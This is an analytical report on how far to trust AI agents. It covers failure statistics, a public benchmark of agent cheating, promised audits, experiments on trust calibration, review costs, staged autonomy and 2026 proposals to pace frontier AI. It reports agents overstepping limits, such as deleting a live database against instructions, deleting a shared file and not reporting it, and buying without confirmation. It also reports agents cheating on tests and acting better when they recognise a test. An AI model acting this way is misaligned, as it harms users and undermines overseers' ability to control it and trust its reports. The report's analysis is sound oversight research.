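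Public records of agent failures, like the reports of coding agents misusing files, can show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them as severe, meaning the harm was critical or could not be undone. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many failures went unreported.

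### Why an agent's record goes out of date

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the system and its tasks stay the same. Planes change slowly, but a company may replace the model behind an agent several times a year. Suppose a business has seen 10,000 clean tasks from the old model and 100 from the new one. If it ignores the old record, the upper bound on the new model's failure rate is 3%. If it treats the two models as identical, the bound is 0.03%. A compromise is to count each old task as a fraction *w* of a new one:

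| Value of an old task (*w*) | Upper bound on the new failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.27% |
| 1 | 0.03% |

The answer depends almost entirely on *w*, and a business has no good way to measure *w* before it has used the new model. The same problem arises when the agent's task or permissions change. For example, a business can learn very little from ten thousand clean tasks that involved only reading files about what an agent will do once it can delete them.

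Some evidence carries over to a new model. If an agent has no access to a customer database, a new model is unlikely to delete it, and backups work whichever model made the mistake. A company can also rerun its old tests on a new model within hours, though these catch only the kinds of failure someone thought to test for. If none of the supplier's last 20 updates made the agent less reliable, the chance that the next one will is probably below 14%, by the same reasoning as for tasks. That is still a high risk for a business that lets the agent work unsupervised.

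Tests can also overstate how well an agent will do in ordinary use. NIST, the US standards agency, found that agents sometimes solve a test task with information they would not have in the real setting. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for agents that broke the rules of its tests. The institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. An agent that recognizes a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use. Testers can also be wrong about what an agent can reach, as they were in some of the 2026 incidents.

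Rabanser and colleagues give three examples of agents that did well in internal assessments and then failed in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. These cases show that an organization can misjudge its own agent even with test results that users don't have, though three failures are too few to show how often internal assessments are wrong.

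### How much agents differ in public tests

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from their developers. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

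The benchmark covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
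| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are too large for any single level of trust in "AI agents" to be right for all of them. A model's record can also go out of date quickly. In the table, Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5, so someone who had learned from experience how far to trust the old model would have trusted the new one too little, at least on this measure.

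Small differences in the ranking are less informative. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model may not cheat less than Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan repeats each version of a scenario five times, but repeats provide little evidence of how an agent would behave in a different situation. An agent that never cheated in 25 unrelated scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of situations like them.

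The ranking also depends on the kind of failure. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's on cheating, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A business whose agent handles email from strangers might care more about resisting such attacks than about cheating.

Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but this makes it harder for others to check whether the scenarios are realistic.

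### The audits promised for 2026

Outside auditors could see more than a public test can, including failures that happen inside the company. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord itself set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the companies agreed to in December:

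| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

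One purpose of the controls is to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The summer's incidents were failures of this kind, so the auditors will at least be examining a relevant problem.

Hiring an auditor is a much weaker commitment than passing an audit. Stan notes that the companies set no deadline for completing the audits. Each company will also choose its own auditor, who may want to keep the client. Boeing's safety reviewers had a similar conflict of interest, though as employees they were less independent than an outside firm would be. The audits would inform the public most if the auditors could examine undisclosed incidents and publish how many they found. That would help outsiders estimate *f*, the share of failures they normally hear about.

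The US government may also know more than it publishes. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House decided not to release its framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI. There may be good security reasons for this, but businesses and the public can't base their trust on standards they haven't seen.

### Would buyers act on the figures?

Gray Swan's tracker is too new for anyone to know whether it affects sales, but a buyer would have good reason to act on large differences between agents. If an agent does 1,000 tasks a month and each case of cheating costs $50 to fix, replacing an agent that cheats on 14.1% of tasks with one that cheats on 4.1% would save $5,000 a month, which might easily outweigh a higher price. The saving would be smaller if the buyer's tasks offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, as they may.

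A business can check for a difference between failure rates of 14.1% and 4.1% by trying each agent on about 130 of its own tasks and inspecting the results carefully. This would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the agents instead failed on 0.2% and 0.1% of tasks, it would need about 23,500 tasks for each to have the same chance. A single business can therefore compare agents that fail often, but it needs pooled data to compare agents that rarely fail.

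Even a buyer with good figures may not use them. In the forecasting experiments, many people saw the model do better than the human and still chose the human. Professional buyers may be more disciplined, but they have to consider price, speed and the cost of switching suppliers. They are also often not the people who will work with the agent.

### Incentives to trust too much or too little

An organization can know how reliable a system is and still rely on it too much or too little, because the people who decide don't bear all the costs. Suppose an agent would save a company $100,000 a year, with a 2% chance of a failure that costs the company $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000 − 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $80,000, so the company should use it. But if the manager who decides would get a $2,000 bonus for using the agent and lose a job worth $200,000 if it failed, the manager would expect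 to lose $2,000 and refuse.

Now suppose a failure would cost $10 million, of which $9.5 million would fall on customers and strangers. Using the agent would cause an average net loss of $100,000 a year to everyone combined, but the company would still expect to gain $90,000 because it would pay only $500,000 for a failure. Making the company liable for the whole loss would remove this incentive, but it could also make managers like the one in the first example even more cautious.

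Competition adds pressure to trust a system too early. A US House committee investigating the 737 MAX concluded in 2020 that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. Boeing had also promised airlines that their pilots would not need simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down MCAS. AI developers face similar pressure when a rival releases an agent that needs less supervision.

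Sunk costs can have the same effect, since a company that has reorganized its work around an agent may not want to hear that the agent is unreliable. But GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024 even though it had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

Regulators have more reason to fear blame for approving a bad system than for delaying a good one. If a driverless car kills someone, the victim can be identified and the regulator may have to explain its decision in public, but nobody can identify any people who would have lived if driverless cars had been approved sooner. Regulators aren't always cautious, though, as the FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying shows. Grounding a plane that airlines already depend on has immediate and visible costs, while refusing to approve a new one mostly leaves things as they are.

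Fear of blame also affects what companies disclose. RAND warned in 2016 that the backlash from a single crash could stop the driverless-car industry, so a company has a strong motive to play a crash down. Cruise faced $2 million in federal penalties for incomplete and false reports, a small sum next to what GM had invested, but the loss of Cruise's California permits was a much heavier penalty.

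## What helps people match their trust to reliability

Designers have tried to improve people's judgment of automated systems by showing how confident a system is, explaining its output, letting people practice with failures, and changing what they have to review. A method works if people rely on the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures this in cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. It defines over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers the person switches to, and under-reliance as the share of right AI answers the person does not switch to.

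Average trust can hide whether a remedy works. Suppose a person and an AI disagree in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed | Advice handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 56 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 74 | 68 |
| General warning about AI errors | 42 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 54 | 60 |
| Useful confidence display | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 75 | 81 |

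In this example, the warning reduces over-reliance but does more harm than good, because the person also rejects good advice more often. The display hardly changes how much advice the person follows, but it helps them follow the right advice.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust and found that none took place in the field. Many tested decision aids that give a person one answer or warning at a time. The survey's search ended in November 2022, before today's AI agents existed.

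### Showing how confident the system is

Confidence scores could help people decide which answers to check. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their original answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half of the puzzles. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fit the answer (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), but by only 2 points when the label was misleading.

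| AI's answer | AI's confidence | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Right | High | Stuck with a wrong answer a little over a third of the time |
| Right | Low | Stuck with a wrong answer more than four-fifths of the time |
| Wrong | High | Gave up a right answer nearly a third of the time |
| Wrong | Low | Gave up a right answer about an eighth of the time |

(These are approximate conversions of the odds that the paper reports.)

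Misleading labels increased both over-reliance and under-reliance. The labels fit the answer on eight puzzles and misled on seven, so they were almost useless as a guide, but people still followed them. Every participant saw labels on every puzzle, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

Participants also rated the advice's usefulness on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice scored 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Advice with fitting labels scored 2.21, and advice with misleading labels 2.09. A company that tuned its AI to please users would have more reason to make it sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

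People can learn to correct for a consistent bias. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of colored dots, then an AI's judgment of which color had more dots, with a confidence score. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

One version of the AI was overconfident, typically reporting about 50% confidence when it was wrong and 88% when it was right. Participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but 19% in the last ten, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers. In the version where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the others.

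The overconfident AI's scores were poorly calibrated, but they separated right answers from wrong ones well. The labels in the puzzle experiment hardly separated them at all. This suggests that people can cope with scores that are too high or too low, as long as the scores separate right answers from wrong ones and people soon learn which answers were right.

Even good confidence scores may not improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which showing people an AI's confidence helped calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. One possible reason is that people have no better option than the AI. If an AI is 60% likely to be right and the person alone would be right half the time, the person should still follow the AI.

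These experiments used single answers, and confidence is harder to display for an agent. An agent that is 99% reliable on each of 50 independent steps has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake, so high confidence scores for each step could lead people to trust it too much on the whole task.

### Explanations and stated limitations

*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that confidence levels significantly improved how well people's reliance matched the AI's correctness, but written explanations did not. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If people act on that confidence, they will follow more advice, both good and bad. An explanation should still help if people can spot a wrong answer from the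 reasoning behind it.

Fregosi and colleagues cite research in which explanations convinced people that wrong advice was right, and other research in which misleading explanations caused people to reject correct advice. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw more of how a model worked became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much information.

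Explanations can still help if they give people a reason to doubt the answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations of where and why an AI might fail improved reliance more than general accounts of its reasoning did. A coding agent, for example, might list the parts of a program it has not tested so that the developer knows where to look.

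A company can also describe a system's limitations before people use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some saw no examples beforehand, and others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. Another group saw both kinds and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

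Whether the examples were good or bad made no significant difference. The group that learned about the limitations rated individual cases differently from the group without examples, but not consistently. The two groups' overall trust in the system did not differ once the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds. Participants' trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but they did not see the correct diagnoses, so they had little chance to learn. They also never had to decide whether to follow the AI, so the study measured trust and not reliance.

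Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the instructions they received beforehand, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual predictions and the AI's performance, and the instructions explained about 3%. However, the AI performed better on some sets than on others, so this gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same trust ratings. For the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained about 6% of the variation and the instructions another 5%.

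### Practice with failures

People may learn more from experiencing a failure than from reading about one, as the life-support experiment suggested. In a driving-simulator experiment with 47 people, researchers warned some drivers that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the automated car's sensors, and let those drivers experience a malfunction during practice. About half the drivers in the experiment then had a malfunction during the main drive. Among those who had received no warning, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale, then recovered, while it barely changed among those who had been warned, from 5.75 to 5.67.

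Steady trust is reasonable if drivers already expected an occasional malfunction. But the preparation did not significantly lower their trust at the start, so it may have made them more tolerant of failure without making them more cautious. Watching the road more closely near a white truck would be better evidence of calibrated trust, but the experiment did not test for this. The two groups that had a malfunction were also small, with 11 and 12 people.

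Training can create overtrust or undertrust if the failures it includes are unrepresentative. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses, but two of the 20 cases in a training session are failures. Trainees who took this as the normal rate would expect failures 100 times too often. Trainers could avoid this by stating the true rate while using the extra failures to show people what a failure looks like. If the training covered only one kind of failure, people might still miss the others.

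People can also judge a system on tasks they understand before trusting it on tasks they don't. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people work with an AI that identified familiar and unfamiliar shapes or animals. When the AI had just identified a familiar one correctly, the odds that people would accept its answer for an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. This shortcut is useful if the AI is about equally reliable on both kinds of task, but it would mislead someone who judged an agent's database work by how well it writes tests.

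### Planting errors to test reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers are still paying attention. If a reviewer misses them, the employer could give that person a break, different work or more training.

Companies can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose a company plants 20 errors, and a reviewer finds 12 of them along with 6 real ones. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, the reviewer catches about 60% of errors, so the work contained about 10 real errors and about 4 remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

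Anthropic's experiment shows that this kind of test can work for agents, since it revealed that most testers would approve a dangerous command. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether regular tests would keep people alert. Regular tests might do so, because reviewers would see dangerous requests more often. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous and the company adds one planted request for every 50 real ones, reviewers will see dangerous requests about 20 times as often.

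This kind of test detects over-reliance but not under-reliance, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Employers would also need to count how much sound work reviewers reject. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that measures of attention can become targets. Reviewers might, for example, learn to look only for the kinds of error their employer plants.

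### Fewer and more informative requests

Asking people to review less could reduce approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent act freely within set limits, using automated checks where no judgment is needed, and grouping related changes into a single review. For consequential actions, they suggest that the agent present several options instead of one to accept or reject. They do not test these measures.

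Suppose an automated filter passes 99% of safe requests and flags 95% of dangerous ones for a person to review, and the dangerous requests it misses go ahead. Of 1,000 requests, one of them dangerous, the person would see about 11, and roughly one in 11 would be dangerous. If people caught 13.6% of dangerous requests without the filter, as the testers did, they would need to catch only 14.3% of those it flagged to stop as many as before (0.95 × 14.3% = 13.6%). If the filter flagged only half of the dangerous requests, they would need to catch 27%. Even a filter that is far from perfect can therefore improve safety if reviewers become much more attentive.

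Grouping an agent's changes into one review at the end lets a developer undo bad edits, but the review comes too late if the agent has permanently deleted a file.

Another suggestion is to have people record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance on advice. Some over-reliance remained in the puzzle experiment, where everyone answered first and many still gave up correct answers when the AI confidently gave wrong ones. People working with an agent could write their own plan before reading the agent's, but this would use up some of the time the agent saves. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, so companies may be reluctant to offer them.

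### Repairing trust after a failure

Researchers have also tested what a system can say to regain people's trust after a mistake. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 robot studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood said the overall benefit compared with no attempt at repair was "so small that it's not practically meaningful."

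An apology does not make a robot more reliable, so a small effect on trust is not necessarily bad. A message meant to restore calibration should raise trust only if the system has improved. Pareek and colleagues came close to testing this with an AI that was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Before the last ten, some participants saw an apology, a denial, a promise to do better or a notice that the AI's model had been updated, while others saw no message.

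The drop in accuracy from 80% to 20% lowered average trust by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. At the end, participants who had seen the update notice trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than those who had seen no message, although its accuracy was the same. The notice therefore affected trust about as much as the drop in accuracy did. It raised trust above its original level, while denial had the worst result.

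A true update notice is useful evidence, because the old failures may no longer be typical. But the AI always improved after the notice, so the experiment can't show whether people would have realized if the notice had been false. A better experiment would vary both the notice and whether the AI improved. A company could make such notices more informative by showing how the new model did on tasks the old one failed.

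When a robot makes a promise, people can check whether it keeps it. *Robot Broken Promise?* found that trust fell more when a robot made a promise and broke it than when it gave a general apology. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a similar result, that a broken promise damaged trust more than no response did. The larger loss of trust is reasonable, because a second failure after a promise is evidence that both the robot's work and its promises are unreliable.

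Other messages may restore trust that the system has not earned. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot regained the most trust by blaming external factors for its failure. A company would therefore have a motive to blame external factors even when its own system was at fault.

The cause of a failure also affects whether an explanation helps. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining an error restored people's belief in a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, whether the partner was human or robot. Explaining a deliberate choice restored only their belief in the partner's ability. This distinction makes sense for agents too, because evidence that an agent is competent gives its operator no reason to expect that it will respect a restriction it has knowingly worked around before.

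## What miscalibrated trust means for the pace of deployment

Better displays and training will not make everyone's trust match a system's reliability. Companies and regulators still have to decide how much an agent may do unsupervised, and how soon. The right pace depends partly on whether people trust the system too much or too little.

### When a human review is worth its cost

The smallest decision of this kind is whether someone should review an action before an agent takes it. By the standard used earlier for checking automation, a review is worthwhile when its cost, *c*, is less than the harm it prevents on average:

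*c* < *p*·*d*·*H*

(This is the earlier standard for when an operator should check, with *p* in place of 1 − *r* and *H* in place of *L*.)

Suppose one action in 10,000 fails and each failure costs $5,000, so unreviewed actions lose $0.50 each on average. A reviewer who catches 90% of failures saves $0.45 per action, while one who catches 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, saves $0.07. If a review costs $0.10, the reviewer has to catch 20% of failures to break even, so only the first reviewer is worth paying for.

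But ten cents pays for only six seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour, and few people could catch 90% of failures that quickly. A slower review would catch more, but a review longer than 30 seconds would cost more than even a perfect reviewer could save. Reviewing fewer actions makes more sense. If a filter flagged 1% of the safe actions and 95% of the failures, about one flagged action in 106 would be a failure. Even a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of the flagged failures would save about $6.40 per review.

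Miscalibrated trust distorts this decision because operators have to guess *p*. An operator who thinks the agent fails once in 100,000 actions would value a review that catches 90% of failures at 4.5 cents, and skip it. If the operator thought it failed once in 1,000, they would value the same review at $4.50, and might spend four minutes reviewing an action that needs less than 30 seconds.

The formula also leaves out whether failures happen together. Imagine that 10,000 users each have the agent take one action a day. If failures are independent, about one user a day loses $5,000. If instead all copies of the agent share a flaw that makes them fail together on one day in 10,000, the users will go 27 years on average without a failure and then lose $50 million at once. The formula gives the same result for both cases, although insurance and backups are much more likely to cope with the first.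 It also treats irreversible losses like any others, which is a poor fit for deaths or for a loss that would bankrupt the company.

Accountability is another omission. A hospital may want a named person to answer for each decision, even if their review prevents little harm. But a reviewer who catches one failure in seven has little control over the outcome, so the hospital would mainly be choosing whom to blame.

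### When trust runs ahead and when it lags

If users trust an agent too much, the autonomy they want for it is a poor guide to how much the agent should have. Users who have never seen it fail will want fewer interruptions, and a company that keeps interrupting them may lose them to a rival. The popularity of auto-approval is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, and companies should extend autonomy only when measured performance justifies it.

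If trust lags behind reliability, waiting also does harm. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, estimated this harm for driverless cars by comparing their release once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They repeated the comparison for 500 possible futures, with different assumptions about how the cars would improve and spread. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years. In some, the long-run difference was more than half a million lives.

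The first self-driving cars would provide little of the benefit of early release. About 36,000 people die on US roads each year. Cars that were 10% safer and did 10% of the driving would prevent about 360 of those deaths, while cars that were 80% safer and did half of the driving would prevent about 14,400. The case for early release therefore rests mainly on reaching that second stage sooner, which requires that the cars improve through use on the road and that people are willing to ride in them.

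One objection to releasing self-driving cars when they are only 10% safer than the average human driver is that nobody could confirm the improvement before release. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring a death rate even to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, since a sober and careful driver might be safer driving than riding in such a car. Early release also exposes pedestrians to a risk they did not choose, though human driving does too.

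Waymo's record has partly settled the debate over whether autonomous cars are safe enough to deploy. Its cars already crash far less often than human drivers, so the question for Waymo is how quickly to expand. The safety question remains open for companies that don't publish their mileage.

Early release also risks a backlash, and whether that risk is worth taking depends heavily on how long the backlash would last. Suppose early release brings a technology's benefits forward by *w* years, but adds a probability *q* of a failure that halts the technology for *y* years. If the benefit is the same every year, early release is better on average when *q* × *y* < *w*. With a three-year head start and a 15-year halt, *q* has to be below 20%. With a two-year halt, early release is better for any *q*.

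### Does one bad failure set a technology back for years?

Orders for new American nuclear reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the usual example of lost trust slowing deployment. According to the US Energy Information Administration, utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only 13 from 1975 to 1978, including two in 1978, and later canceled all 13. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil shock, while high interest rates and rising construction costs made reactors harder to finance. After the accident, utilities ordered no new reactors for decades.

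The accident can't have caused a decline of about 95% that came before it, but it may have prevented a recovery. It also affected plants already under construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year and then imposed new requirements, which added to delays and costs. It's hard to say how much they added, because costs were rising anyway. Some of the new requirements were a sensible response to what investigators had learned, so we shouldn't count all of the delay as a public overreaction.

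Other countries reacted differently to nuclear accidents. France's state-owned utility kept building dozens of reactors after Three Mile Island. The backlash was clearer in Italy, where voters rejected nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the last reactors had closed by 1990.

More recent failures have mostly hurt the company responsible. Waymo opened a commercial service in Arizona nine months after Uber's test car killed a pedestrian there. Cruise lost its robotaxi business after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, but Waymo kept expanding rapidly. The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again 20 months after grounding it.

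These few cases can't show how likely a long backlash is, but they suggest *y* is often closer to two years than to 15. It may be even shorter for AI agents, because a company can correct software and release it again within days. A reactor takes years to build, and investors have to believe it will be allowed to run. *y* could be longer after a disaster involving many copies of an agent, since the public would have less reason to blame a single company's carelessness.

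### Widening autonomy in stages

A staged release addresses both overtrust and undertrust. It provides performance data that should limit overtrust, and it lets cautious people see a system work before they depend on it.

One way to stage autonomy is by task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. Its five levels describe the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A capable agent can have little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action. The paper also separates autonomy from "agency," which depends partly on the agent's tools. For example, an agent with many tools may stop often to ask for advice, and one that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision.

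Requiring approval protects users only if they pay attention, whereas removing an agent's ability to delete files protects them even if nobody is watching. Moving an agent from "observer" to "approver" may therefore achieve little when *d* is 13.6%. A company could begin by letting an agent act freely where the results can be undone, while limiting or carefully reviewing permanent deletions and payments.

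A company can also start with a small fleet or a few users and expand in stages. After *N* tasks without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*N*. At that rate, a next stage of *N* tasks would produce three failures on average, and one of 10*N* tasks would produce 30. The risk in each stage therefore depends on its size relative to the number of tasks already completed. A company that hears about failures quickly can stop before all 30 happen. A small fleet also limits the damage if every copy has the same flaw.

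California does something like this with driverless cars, issuing separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering a service to the public. It also withdraws autonomy. After a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck in August 2023, the Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet while it investigated. That was more than six weeks before the dragging incident, so the smaller fleet reduced the public's exposure to the cars but did not prevent the accident.

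Regulators and companies would do better to decide in advance how many failures should trigger a withdrawal, because they may otherwise overreact to a vivid failure. Suppose an agent should fail no more than once in 10,000 actions on average. If a company withdraws autonomy after a single failure, an agent that exactly meets this target has a 63% chance of losing it within 10,000 actions. If the company instead waits for four failures, that chance falls to about 2%, while an agent that fails ten times as often still has about a 99% chance of losing its autonomy.

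That rule suits ordinary failures, but a single failure may be enough if it reveals a new danger, such as an agent knowingly working around a restriction. Staging also can't reveal disasters too rare to appear in a small trial, and an agent's record on easy tasks may not predict how it behaves with more power.

### What the 2026 proposals make the pace depend on

In 2026, leaders of AI companies began asking for limits on how fast the most advanced models improve. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Deciding how much autonomy to give an existing agent is a separate matter, but both decisions raise the question of what evidence should come first.

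In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that risk prevention needs time to keep up with capabilities. He also acknowledged that people can die because of delay, noting that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside companies, and slow the use of AI to build more capable AI.

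The last of these includes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. This restricts the model by task, since the company could still use it for other work. A government agency could extend the waiting period.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

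A waiting period ties the pace of deployment to elapsed time, which helps only if someone uses that time to look for failures. Two weeks may not be enough even to hear about a failure, since Ford took about that long to learn of the fatal crash in San Antonio. Anthropic's decision about January depends more directly on safety work, but Anthropic itself will judge whether that work is good enough.

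Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a 14-day waiting period is far too short. If a model beyond human control is six generations away, six waiting periods would delay it by only 84 days. Over the same six generations, the longer periods that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months. That is still too short for Lifland (2026), who argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks the slowdown would probably need international agreement. These calculations count only the delay, and a short wait could be worth more if evaluators found a serious problem and had the power to extend it.

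Others object to who would set the rules or benefit from them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responded to the September essay by asking whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who called the November plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford its fixed costs and small ones can't. The strength of Sacks's objection depends on which models the law would cover. Amodei describes it as legislation for frontier AI, which could exempt most small custom models.

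OpenAI's leaders would make the pace depend on capability and safeguards instead of time. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow.

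OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if choosing among eight equally likely options. Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity measures only the first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems. Kaplan warns that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

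In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that those models may differ, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

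Perplexity is also a poor guide to how often an agent will fail. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' accuracy improved greatly over two years while their reliability improved only slightly. For anyone deciding how far to trust an agent, the safeguards are therefore the more important part of OpenAI's proposal. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is similar to *d* in the review formula. Companies could measure this by planting errors, as they can with human reviewers.

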